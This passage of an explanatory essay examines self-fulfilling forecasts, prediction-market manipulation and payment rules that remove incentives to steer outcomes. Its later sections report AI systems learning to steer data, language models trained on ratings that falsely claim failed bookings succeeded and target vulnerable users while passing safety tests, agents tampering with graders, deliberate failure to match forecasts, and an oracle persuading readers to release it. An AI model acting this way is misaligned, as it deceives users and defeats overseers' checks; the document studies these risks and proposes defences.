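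Retraining can also favour one self-fulfilling forecast over another without any search. In a comment on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy describes a system that predicts either A or B. When it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B the other 1%. When it predicts B, B always happens. The system assumes that its predictions have no effect, and predicts each outcome as often as it has seen it. If it starts with equal numbers of each, B happens 50.5% of the time, so after retraining it predicts B slightly more often. If its developers always retrain it on only the latest round, it predicts A only about 18% of the time after 100 rounds, and eventually stops predicting A.

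Retraining doesn't select for whatever is easiest to predict. The post *Predictors as Agents* originally argued that a powerful predictor would choose the self-fulfilling forecast with the best score, but its author later withdrew the argument. If a system predicts A 70% of the time and B 30%, and whatever it predicts always happens, the new data contain the same 70% and 30%. Retraining on these data wouldn't tend to increase the share of B, even if B is easier to predict in detail. In Kosoy's example, by contrast, A's share falls because A sometimes doesn't happen when predicted.

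Finding the optimal forecast is harder than finding a stable one. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that developers can check whether a model is stable using only the outcomes it produces. To check that it is optimal, they have to compare it with every alternative, judging each by the outcomes it would produce. A system is therefore unlikely to find the most advantageous influence unless its training or reasoning compares the effects of different forecasts.

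### When ordinary training doesn't reward influence

John_Maxwell objects to the Predict-O-Matic story on the grounds that ordinary machine learning makes no such comparison. Developers collect past situations and outcomes, then adjust the model until it predicts those outcomes well. The model's forecasts during training can't change those outcomes, so training doesn't reward the model for influencing events. He also argues that even if the data include facts about the model itself, it will treat them like facts about anything else.

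Lukas Finnveden replied in the comments that this holds for a fixed set of past data but not for live forecasts. If the system forecasts real events and is then scored in training on what happens, versions that make self-fulfilling forecasts will score better. John_Maxwell accepted that his argument was about learning from fixed data and not about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards.

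Oesterheld and colleagues distinguish further between training methods, some of which don't reward influence even when forecasts can affect the outcomes used in training. Suppose the newspaper's system reports 10% and is then trained by checking how a slightly different report would have scored on the outcome that occurred. On average, neither a higher nor a lower report would have scored better, so the system stays at 10%. But if training tries reports of both 10% and 5% and compares their scores, 5% scores better, because the lower report also makes runs rarer. The table shows what different methods reward.

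| How developers train or choose the system | Does influence improve its score? | Result in the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| Fit it to past outcomes that it couldn't affect | No | Depends on the past data |
| Use live outcomes, treating each as given when adjusting the system | No | Tends towards 10% or 90%, depending on the start |
| Try different live forecasts and reinforce those that score best | Yes | About 3% after small adjustments from 10%, or 100% after a wide search |
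| Run several versions and keep the one with the best live score | Yes | 100%, if one version reports it |

The last method is easy to overlook because each version may have learned only from past data. But a developer who keeps the version with the best live score is still selecting for influence on outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an automatic search over training settings can have the same effect.

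John_Maxwell's objection applies to AlphaBet, the forecasting system that learned from events that had already happened. FutureWorld learns from rewards on the next day's events, so its training is closer to rewarding influence on those events. It would start to do so if someone published the forecasts each evening and enough people acted on them before the outcome.

Removing the reward for influence doesn't guarantee that a system won't seek it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a trained model may pursue a different objective in new situations. John_Maxwell later suggested, in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, that a system could make self-fulfilling forecasts because it believed that extremely good predictors exist, without recognising itself as one.

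Even an honest system with no interest in influencing the outcome would have to give the newspaper a number, and either 10% or 90% would be correct. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) calls for any choice between such forecasts to follow criteria that people have written down in advance and others can audit. Because both forecasts would be accurate if published, those criteria would have to include something other than accuracy, such as whether the depositors keep their money.

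## Forecasters who can act on what they forecast

The newspaper's system can affect the bank only by publishing a number. Someone who had bet on a bank run could also help cause one, for example by withdrawing a large deposit and spreading rumours. Insurers faced this problem centuries ago, because a policy on a stranger's life pays its holder when the stranger dies.

### Insuring a stranger's life

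In eighteenth-century London, people could buy insurance on the lives of strangers, including public figures who were known to be ill. Parliament banned this in the Life Assurance Act 1774, condemning "a mischievous kind of gaming" in its preamble. The Act made a policy void unless the buyer had an *insurable interest*, meaning that the death or other insured event would harm the buyer. It also limited the payout to the value of that interest. For example, a lender could insure a borrower's life only up to the amount of the debt.

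The preamble cites gambling as the problem and doesn't mention murder. A 1745 law on marine insurance was more explicit about the danger, attributing the fraudulent destruction of many ships to policies without any insurable interest.

Let G be the payout, H the buyer's own loss if the event happens, and K the cost of causing it, including the expected punishment. Causing the event pays if

G − H > K.

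For a stranger, H is zero, so K is the only deterrent. The 1774 Act requires H to be positive and G to be no larger than H, so there is no net gain even if K is zero.

This works only if the insurer measures H correctly. Suppose an owner has a warehouse worth 200,000 and a policy that pays 300,000 if it burns down. The owner has an insurable interest, but a fire would leave them 100,000 better off. This can happen even if the owner never lied to the insurer, because the building may have lost value after the two sides agreed the figure. Life insurance leaves larger gaps between the payout and the loss. Since 1854, English courts have required an interest only when a life policy starts, so a lender can keep a policy on a borrower's life after the loan is repaid. Husbands and wives can insure each other for any amount, because a spouse's life has no market price.

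Prediction markets generally don't require traders to have an insurable interest. A typical contract pays 1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.30 suggests a 30% chance. Anyone can buy it, whether or not the event would harm them. Requiring an insurable interest would exclude most traders and the information they bring. Chakraborty and Das add in *Trading On A Rigged Game* that traders sometimes have information because they have power over the outcome. For example, a software engineer knows whether a product will ship on time partly because she is one of the people who could delay it.

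### Employees who bet on their own project

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models a company that lets its employees bet on whether a project will finish by a deadline. The employees start with different opinions and receive some private information. Each can also put effort into helping or sabotaging the project. Employees who are more optimistic than the market bet on success and then help the project, while the pessimists bet on failure and then sabotage it.

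How hard an employee pushes depends on how far they disagree with the price. If π is the employee's own estimate of success, p the market price and A a measure of how cautious they are, they keep pushing until the cost of a little more effort equals

(π − p)/A.

Suppose the price is 20%, one employee believes the chance is 50%, and the other believes it is about 6%. Let A be 1 for both, and let a push of size m, measured in log odds, cost m²/2. The optimist pushes the project forward by 0.30 and the pessimist pushes it back by 0.14. Nearly two-thirds of their combined effort cancels out, and the rest raises the price to 20% from the 17.6% it would have been without interference.

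Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that two equally cautious traders, on balance, help the project when the price is below 50% and harm it when the price is above 50%. A given push changes a probability most when that probability is near 50%, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50% has more to gain from pushing. When the project is unlikely to succeed, that trader is the optimist. These bets make the outcome less certain, unlike the accuracy score in the shop example, which rewarded the predictor for making the outcome more certain.

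The company may therefore benefit from a market on a troubled project and be harmed by one on a project that is going smoothly. This conclusion depends on some convenient assumptions, including that traders act as if their own trades couldn't move the price, which Ottaviani and Sørensen admit is perhaps unrealistic. They leave measuring the effect in real companies to later work.

### When traders decide the outcome together

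In Chakraborty and Das's model, the traders affect both the price and the outcome. Two students, Alice and Bob, each have a private opinion of an instructor. They trade one after the other on the instructor's rating, and then each votes 0 (bad) or 1 (good). The rating is the average of their votes. The market pays each trader the score of their forecast minus the score of the one before it, so a trader earns money by moving the price closer to the final rating. Bob may not turn up to trade, in which case he votes honestly.

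Suppose the price starts at 0.5 and the market uses a quadratic score such as the Brier score. If Alice expects Bob to trade, she can raise the price to 0.75 and vote 1. Bob sees this, raises the price to 1 and also votes 1. The rating is then 1, so Alice earns 0.1875 and Bob earns 0.0625. Together they earn the most the market can pay, without needing to communicate or consider their opinions of the instructor.

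Alice stops at 0.75 so that Bob will vote with her. If she moved the price to 0.8, he would earn 0.04 by voting with her but 0.09 by voting 0 and moving the price to 0.5, because his vote would make 0.5 the correct rating.

This first kind of equilibrium occurs when Bob is likely to trade, and the second occurs when he probably won't. In the second, Alice has to predict an honest vote, so her price equals the average rating she expects. Other people can usually work out her private opinion from that price, though her own vote may still be dishonest.

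If Alice thinks there is a 75% chance that Bob likes the instructor, the informative equilibrium appears only when the chance that he stays out of the market is surprisingly high, above about 95%. Her best honest forecast would then be about 0.86. If Bob did trade at that price, he would vote against her, so she takes the risk only when he is almost certain to stay out.

Two people controlling the whole outcome is an extreme case. Chakraborty and Das expect incentives to be weak where each trader has only a small influence, but many popular bets depend on one or two people.

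### Fixed games and a disputed vote

The clearest recent cases come from sports betting. In *point shaving*, players deliberately play badly so that bets on the margin of victory pay off. *Fixer in college hoops scandal receives six years in prison* (Rybaltowski, 2026) reports the sentence of Jalen Smith, who took part in such a scheme in American college basketball. Shane Hennen, a Las Vegas bettor, pleaded guilty to several charges in Philadelphia in October 2026, according to WSKO-AM's *Vegas bettor pleads guilty to game-fixing, point-shaving schemes* (2026). Prosecutors said the bribes were usually between $10,000 and $30,000 per game.

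A bettor can recover a bribe like that quite easily. Standard bets on the margin risk $110 to win $100. If a fix raises the chance of winning to 90%, each dollar staked earns about 72 cents on average, so bets totaling about $28,000 would on average cover a $20,000 bribe.

Changing a single moment of a game is easier still. Prosecutors accuse the baseball pitcher Emmanuel Clase of arranging individual pitches with bettors, who they say won at least $400,000. Clase pleaded not guilty. Law360's *Gambler Tells Jury Crew Bet On Guardians Inside Pitch Info* reports that a member of the betting ring testified to making tens of thousands of dollars on Clase's pitches. After the charges, major American bookmakers limited bets on single pitches to $200.

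Traders can also profit by changing how the market judges an outcome. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract with about $7 million in trades paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it hadn't. Holders of a digital token decide disputed contracts by voting, and reports at the time attributed about a quarter of the votes to one holder with three accounts. Polymarket accepted that the result contradicted its own guidance but gave no refunds. It isn't clear from the public evidence how much that holder had bet, so the case illustrates how someone could influence a judgement but isn't a proven fraud.

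Some outcomes are easy to influence. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words. Traders had bet about $84,000 on whether anyone would say them on the call. There is no sign that Armstrong had bet on them himself. *CFTC Committee Raises Prediction Market Manipulation Concerns* (Janvrin, 2026) reports that, at a later meeting of advisers to the American regulator, Armstrong proposed a framework for assessing problematic contracts. At the same meeting, the head of the exchange operator CME Group questioned whether some markets were too easy to manipulate.

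### How inside information differs

ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026) describes insider trading in prediction markets as betting by people with a connection to the event. This description covers both people who have secret information about the event and people who can change it. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, reports a criminal charge against a soldier who allegedly bet $33,000 on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, and ended up with over $400,000. If the charge is true, he profited from a secret, and the people on the other side of his trades lost money. But the capture would presumably have gone ahead without his bets, whereas a basketball player who takes a bribe to miss shots changes what happens in the game.

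Whether a bet involves manipulation or only inside information depends on whether the outcome would have been different without the bet. In Clase's case, a pitcher would be passing on inside information if he told a friend about a pitch he had already decided to throw, but manipulating the outcome if he chose the pitch because of the bet. The bet would win either way, so the betting records alone might not show which had happened.

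Trading on inside information can make a price more accurate, which is why some economists tolerate it. But it can also lead to manipulation. An official who knows about a planned raid and has bet that it will happen by Friday has a reason to oppose postponing it.

### Paying more for the outcome the principal wants

Shi and colleagues looked for scoring rules that reward accuracy without rewarding harm, and called them *principal-aligned*. For a yes-or-no event the condition is simple. Whatever the forecaster has reported, the bad outcome must never pay them more than the good one. If r is the reported chance that the shop opens late and S is the payment, then

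S(r, late) ≤ S(r, on time) for every r.

This works whether the company locks the forecast or lets the predictor revise it. With a locked forecast, the predictor gains nothing by causing a delay, because a late outcome pays no more than an on-time one. If the predictor can revise the forecast, then under a proper rule a small increase in the true risk changes the best expected payment by S(r, late) − S(r, on time), which is never positive here.

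The shop's accuracy score fails this test. It paid 30 minus 100 times the Brier penalty, so a delay paid 100(2r − 1) more than an on-time opening. That difference is 20 when r is 0.6 and 100 when r is 1. The company can fix this by adding a bonus of 100 if the shop opens on time. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honest reporting is still best.

The table shows what the predictor expects to earn after its costs.

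| Payment rule | Leave at 0.6 | Lower to 0.1 | Raise to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 6 | 18.5 | 19.5 |
| Accuracy score plus 100 if on time | 46 | 108.5 | 29.5 |
| The same, with every payment divided by ten | 4.6 | 8.6 | 1.6 |

The company should want the outcome in the last row, where the predictor prevents the delay. Its expected cost is then about 41, including 20 for the trouble with deliveries, compared with 60 if it hires nobody. As with the fixed premium, though, the payment does not depend on that trouble.

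A similar condition works for completion times. Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, consider a worker who helps to forecast when a task will finish and then does it. If the score only penalises the squared error, a worker who forecast 20 days and finishes in 15 does best by pretending to work for another five. Bacon and colleagues require a proper score that also falls as the task takes longer. For tasks of up to 30 days, one such score is

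−60x + 2xf − f²,

where f is the forecast and x the actual time. With a forecast of 20, finishing on day 15 scores −700 and finishing on day 20 scores −800. The worker no longer gains by waiting, and the best forecast is still the average time they expect.

### Why the cost grows with the number of forecasters

A company can use an ordinary prediction market to consult many people cheaply. With the market scoring rule from Alice and Bob's example, most of the payments cancel, because each trader receives their own score minus the previous forecast's score. If the company uses 100 times the Brier penalty and starts the forecast at 0.5, it pays at most 25 in total, however many traders take part.

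Bonuses add up across forecasters instead of cancelling out. Someone who moves the forecast of a delay from 0 to 1 earns 100 if the shop opens late and loses 100 if it opens on time, so removing their reason to cause the delay takes a bonus of 200. The company doesn't know in advance who will do this, so under this simple scheme it promises every forecaster 200. With ten forecasters, it may pay up to 2,025 instead of 25, and with twenty, up to 4,025.

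Shi and colleagues prove that no principal-aligned mechanism avoids this. With n forecasters, any such mechanism costs, in the worst case, an amount proportional to n times what an unaligned one would cost. Reducing every payment doesn't change that ratio, and it gives the forecasters less reason to do research. Shi and colleagues found a similar result when they restricted what the forecasters could do.

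The company could recover some of the money by charging forecasters to take part. Forecasters would lose their fee if the shop opened late, much as if they had bought shares in the project. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, reach the same idea by studying a related problem in which experts also recommend what the principal should do. They show that suitable rules amount to giving or selling experts shares in the project, and that no expert may bet against it.

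This restricts what the principal can learn. In this setting, a rule can strictly reward an honest estimate of how well the project will go on average, but not an honest probability for each outcome. A company that cares whether the shop opens a day late or a month late might want the probability of each.

Employees often already have a stake in the project, which may make the bonuses unnecessary. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) studies two workers who trade on a project while deciding each week how hard to work. If hard work already carries a net reward within a suitable range, they work hard and forecast honestly. If hard work would leave them worse off, they slack off. In both cases they work as hard as they would have without the market. The market can change their behaviour when working hard and slacking off would otherwise leave them equally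 well off. This result assumes that each worker believes the other doesn't plan ahead, but the underlying idea is plausible. An employee who would lose a promotion over a late project has their own H, like an owner with an insurable interest, and the market is dangerous only if they can win more than H from it.

### What an accurate price leaves out

Ottaviani and Sørensen's model gives some support to the idea that prices in a manipulated market can still be right. In the model, the price correctly combines the traders' starting opinions with all their information and the effects of their manipulation. Ottaviani and Sørensen expect this to fail under other assumptions about how people treat risk.

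Accurate prices let a company prepare a backup plan when the chance of success falls, even if it doesn't know that its own staff are responsible. But suppose that 80 of 100 projects would finish on time without a market, and employees who bet on delays reduce this to 60. A market that prices each project at 60% is perfectly calibrated, even though it has caused 20 extra delays. If each delay costs the company 100, the market has cost it 2,000.

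Chakraborty and Das's first kind of equilibrium is a more extreme example. Suppose Alice and Bob both privately think the instructor is bad, but Alice expects Bob to disagree. She raises the price, he follows, and both vote 1. The final price matches the rating exactly, but the rating is the opposite of what both believe, so a university that checked only the market's accuracy would not detect the problem.

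Comparing the price with what happened shows how accurate the market was, but not whether it did harm, which depends on what would have happened without it. The company could test for harm by opening markets on a random half of its projects and comparing how many in each half finish on time. With 100 projects in each group, it would probably detect a fall in the on-time rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 in each, more than most companies have.

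### When the trader is an AI agent

In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter imagines an AI predictor that bribes a presidential candidate to drop out and then bets on the rival. The reply is that a predictive model can, by default, only make predictions. That is a good answer for a system that only outputs a number, but it no longer applies once someone gives the system a trading account, email and a web browser.

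Such an agent could search thousands of contracts for the few whose outcomes are easy to change. A human fixer has to find a player, bribe him and risk prison, which makes K large. An agent might only need to email a company's press office a question that gets a spokesman to say a particular word. Its owner could still be punished, but may have told the agent only to make money and not know how it does so. Limits on the size of each bet are also less effective if one owner can run many accounts.

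AI agents could also make the collusive equilibrium more common. Alice forecasts honestly only if Bob is likely to stay out of the market. If the software that manages a product's release also trades on the release date, nearly all the people and systems that decide the outcome are traders. Bob can tell what to do from Alice's price alone, and two copies of one model would probably work out the same strategy.

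Principal-aligned payment is harder too. If the company promised every forecaster a bonus of 200 for an on-time opening, one owner could enter a hundred copies of the same agent and collect 20,000 for a single opinion. Paying one bonus per owner would avoid this, but the company would have to know who owns each agent and what else that owner has bet on. An agent promised 200 for an on-time opening still gains from a delay if its owner would win 1,000 by betting on the delay in another market.

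## What experiments with AI systems show

Training might not teach an AI agent to interfere with events, even if the agent could profit by doing so. The first studies of whether training teaches such interference used learners much simpler than today's agents.

### Learners that changed what they had to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learner will raise its score by changing its data instead of predicting the data better. They call the incentive to do this *present* if changing the data would improve the score. A training method *reveals* the incentive if a learner with enough practice would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. Otherwise the incentive stays *hidden*, and the learner behaves as if the incentive didn't exist.

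In the simplest test, the learner predicts two random numbers each round, and its penalty is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected penalty and removes the first number's variance from the next one. This lowers the total expected penalty over the two rounds whenever that variance is above 0.25.

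Ordinary training, which adjusts the learner to reduce its error in the current round, almost never led to the trick, but *population-based training* often did. This method trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. A learner that happened to guess above 0.5 had an easier number to predict, so it tended to score well and be copied. The trick emerged more often with larger populations and more frequent copying.

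A second test used a game in which cooperating lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should never have cooperated. Population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward from each action, also produced it, even without any copying between learners. In three of five runs, the Q-learner cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

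The Q-learner went wrong because it mostly repeated its previous move. Nearly all its cooperation followed cooperation, which earned 0, and nearly all its defection followed defection, which earned −0.5. It therefore rated cooperating at least as highly as defecting, although cooperating earned less in any given round. Setting a learner to ignore future rewards didn't reliably stop it from acting as though it were pursuing them.

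Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that the next learner received the benefits of each learner's behaviour. The results of both tests were then close to those of ordinary training. But with ten learners and copying after every round, the learners still cooperated on up to 20% of moves.

The remedy worked poorly in a more realistic simulation of a news website. A recommender predicted which kind of article each reader would click and put that kind at the top. Seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked the top article visited less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy above 60%, recommenders trained this way had changed their audience more than the others.

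The simulated audience would have changed somewhat under any training method, and it usually ended up with only one type of reader. The evidence for steering is therefore only the extra change under population-based training. The experiment also used tiny models in an invented world. But both methods used the same formula for the score, so a developer who examined only that formula would have missed the difference.

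### Training language models on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) report in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that two later studies, from 2022 and 2023, found that recommender systems can develop incentives to influence their users. In their own experiments, they repeatedly collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a small open language model's conversations and trained the model on those ratings. The model had already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

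| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a broken booking tool | No mention of the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after choosing the harmful option | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users chose it |
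| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking setting, the model improved the record without getting anyone a ticket. In the advice setting, it changed users' choices because those choices led to better ratings later in the conversation. This is the clearest example of steering in the experiment, but Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting was unrealistic because users who took the harmful option enjoyed it afterwards.

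Not every real user would reward harmful advice, so another version of the therapy experiment included only 2% of users who would. The model learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful wishes, while treating everyone else properly. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of finding none with these users. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish this model from the original.

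Attempts to fix the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats, even when they made up 75% of the training data. But adding them improved the model's scores on the standard tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model being trained instead learned to generate questions such as whether the user really wanted to visit New York in this weather. The warehouse firm made a similar change when it responded to better audits by using a contractor.

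Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones. Williams and colleagues point to a separate study that found similar but less harmful effects when models learned from human evaluators. Their own experiments gave similar results with other models of up to 27 billion parameters, although all the models they trained are small and old by the standards of late 2026. Training on longer conversations, of up to ten steps, didn't make the behaviour much worse. They attribute this to unstable training.

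### Forecasters that can only search

Language models that forecast real events usually have much less power over them. Xu et al. describe a forecasting agent as a model that repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it gives a forecast. It might search for news, run a calculation, save a note or pass a task to another model. These actions are meant to gather evidence, but the definition would also cover an agent that can send emails. Xu et al. leave to future work methods for handling the effects of published forecasts on outcomes.

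Developers often train forecasting systems on questions with known answers. Han and colleagues mention one system trained on 110,000 settled Polymarket events and another trained on about 10,000 past questions, both with background research collected in advance. Like AlphaBet, these systems couldn't change the events they forecast. Chai and colleagues give a practical reason not to wait for live outcomes: events can take weeks or months to settle.

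FutureWorld, Han and colleagues' live training system, shortens the wait for outcomes by using questions about the next day. It finds about 2,000 possible questions a day on 72 websites and keeps 500. The system discarded about 36% of questions because they had no available answer by the following evening. Three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

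One question in FutureWorld's separate daily test is which words Google will use on its next call with investors. Someone speaking on the call could determine the answer by choosing what to say, as Coinbase's head did, but FutureWorld's agents can only search.

FutureWorld's training method would also weaken the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts, even if someone published them. The model makes four attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. All four are scored against the same outcome, so if publishing a forecast made that outcome easier to predict, no single attempt would get credit for the change. The incentive would return if each version of the model had its own audience and developers kept the version that scored best, as in the bank example.

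### Agents that trade with real money

Trading agents can at least move prices. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an American prediction-market exchange, from January 12 to March 9, 2026. All six lost money, from 16.0% to 30.8%. The models also traded on Polymarket for the last four weeks of that period, where they lost only 1.1% on average.

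It isn't clear why the results differed so much. On Kalshi the models had to choose from a fixed list of 29 series of markets, while on Polymarket they could look for markets themselves. They also traded less on Polymarket, where one model made no trades and the others made 18 to 155, compared with 129 to 886 on Kalshi over twice the time.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) object in *Foresight Arena* that trading profit reflects timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill. Their benchmark involves no trading and compares an agent's Brier score with that of the market price. Agents submit sealed forecasts, reveal them after a deadline and receive scores once the events settle. Sealing the forecasts stops agents from copying one another, but an agent that could act before an event settled would have the same incentives as the predictor with a locked forecast in the shop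 example.

Other results on AI traders are mixed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts, run by copies of one model, that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days and showed no ability to predict whether prices would rise or fall. But in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), four AI agents made money on simulated Polymarket bets about American economic growth. People often lose money on Polymarket. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* cites an analysis in which more than half of accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections.

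The Kalshi losses suggest that early-2026 models had no reliable advantage over other traders. They are weak evidence about steering, because a trader who can change an outcome doesn't need to be good at forecasting it. Zhang and colleagues' agents could only trade, search the web and keep notes. None could put more than 15% of its account into one market, initially $1,500, which Zhang and colleagues considered too little to affect prices materially. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released much stronger models, but an agent's tools probably matter more for steering than its trading skill.

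Training agents through live trading could reward them for moving a market or influencing an event. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) notes that every exploratory trade on a live market uses real money, and considers large-scale training of this kind infeasible. The expense provides some protection for now, but it would no longer do so if a company had enough money or a sufficiently realistic simulation.

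### Agents that forecast their own success

An agent has far more control over its own work than over an election or a share price. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could check their work on some cases, but their scores came from hidden ones. Each model attempted each task eight times. After each attempt, the same model read a log of the work and forecast the attempt's score on the hidden cases.

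Every model's average forecast was higher than its average hidden score. The difference averaged 21 points across all the models and ranged from 13 for Beam 1.0 to 40 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, on a scale where 0 is the starting solution's score and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable score. The models also gave ranges that should have contained the hidden score 80% of the time. The score was within the range in only 55% of attempts and below it in 44%.

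The models' main error was in forecasting how their work would do on unfamiliar cases. Their work scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the ones they could see, while their forecasts implied a drop of only 5.5 points. The forecasts were still useful for comparing attempts. Choosing the attempt with the highest forecast gave 41% of the possible gain from choosing the best of eight.

These results show overconfidence rather than models steering outcomes to match their forecasts. The models made their forecasts after finishing the work, and they gained nothing from forecasting accurately. They also usually submitted something close to their best version. An agent that deliberately did worse to make its forecast come true would have had smaller forecast errors.

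But agents do have a lot of control over their scores. When Cole and colleagues told Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for the aircraft task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points, even though 38 of its 48 attempts under the longer limit finished within four hours. The stated limit affected how long the agent chose to work, and a reward could presumably do the same.

Suppose a coding agent has a 70% chance of passing a test if it tries, and its developers reward only the accuracy of its forecast. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. If the agent breaks its program on purpose and forecasts a 0% chance of success, the penalty is zero. The agent could score equally well by making success certain and forecasting 100%, but that is usually much harder. In OWE-Bench, an agent could hand back the starting solution, forecast a score of 0 and be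 exactly right.

Like the bonus for opening the shop on time, a reward for success can remove this incentive. If passing earns R and the agent's chance of passing is q, trying earns

qR − q(1 − q),

while deliberate failure earns nothing. Trying is therefore better when R is greater than 1 − q. That means more than 0.3 for the agent with a 70% chance, but more than 0.9 for one with a 10% chance. Hard tasks create the strongest temptation to fail on purpose. A full point for passing makes trying worthwhile whenever there is any chance of success, if effort costs the agent nothing.

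OWE-Bench doesn't test whether agents would respond to this incentive. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model, rewarding one for accurate forecasts about its own work and the other for accuracy plus a point for success. Both would then attempt new tasks of the same difficulty. If the first copy failed more often and predicted its failures well, the developers would still need to check whether it had become less capable. They could offer both copies a reward for success alone and see whether the gap in failure rates closed.

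### Ability, incentive and demonstrated steering

The experiments differ in whether the system could affect the outcome, whether its reward favoured doing so, and whether it did.

| System | Could it change the outcome? | Did its reward favour doing so? | Did the experiment demonstrate steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated news recommender | Yes, by design | Yes, and population-based training revealed the incentive | Yes, in a toy environment |
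| Language models trained on ratings | Yes, both the ratings and some users' choices | Yes | Yes, with simulated users |
| Forecasters trained on next-day events | No, they could only search | No | No |
| Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket | Hardly, because their trades were small | Yes, in principle, because their instructions were to maximise profit | No |
| Agents forecasting their own engineering work | Yes | No, because accurate forecasts earned nothing | No |

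Experiments have tested the accuracy score more directly than the other three payment rules in the shop example. Krueger and colleagues showed that it can lead small learners to make their data easier to predict, but none of these experiments shows a language model doing the same to improve a forecast.

The closest tests of rewarding a low estimate made from records are training on ratings and the Google training run in which a model mentioned its shortcuts less often. In both, the system learned to improve the record without doing better work. OWE-Bench gives a rough idea of how often recent agents try to cheat during ordinary work. Cole and colleagues found that agents tried to raise the score without doing the intended engineering in 38 of 2,912 runs, or 1.3%. Some of these agents tampered with the grading system, but this never raised a score because the real grader ran separately.

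None of these experiments tests the percentage fee, and they provide only a little evidence about the premium. Many agents learn from rewards for good results, but these studies don't make an agent responsible for a loss and then measure how its efforts to prevent that loss burden other people. A test could put an agent in charge of simulated deliveries, penalize it for every accident, and count how many useful journeys it cancels.

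## Designs that limit steering or make it serve the principal

Until someone runs tests like that, developers have to choose between designs based mainly on theory. Some designs try to remove a predictor's reason to steer. Others let the predictor intervene, but reward it according to the principal's gain or limit how much it can do.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An *AI oracle* is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out that it can still do harm because its answers can influence the people who read them. As a worst case, they assume that at least one possible answer would persuade its readers to release the system from its restrictions, and that the system could find that answer.

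Their *counterfactual oracle* can earn a reward only for answers that nobody sees. After it produces an answer, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer. Occasionally the answer stays hidden, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an *erasure*. An automated system then waits for the outcome and grades the answer with a proper scoring rule. The reward is

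I × S(outcome, answer),

where I is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if there wasn't, and S is the score. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing, because the reward is always zero when there are readers. The oracle does best by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody sees its answer. Its answer can't change that outcome, so the usual guarantee of honesty applies.

A counterfactual oracle gets no reward for influencing readers, but its forecasts still influence them. Suppose the bank in the newspaper example has a 20% chance of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle would report 20% and would gain nothing by announcing that a run was certain. Once readers saw the 20%, the chance would fall to about 16%. If the chance without a forecast were 70%, publishing that figure would raise it to about 72%.

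Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised the profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have come true after publication. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished forecasts but not on published ones. This shows that a simple learner can learn to predict what would happen without its forecasts. The network couldn't plan to manipulate anyone, so the experiment doesn't show that the design would restrain a system that could.

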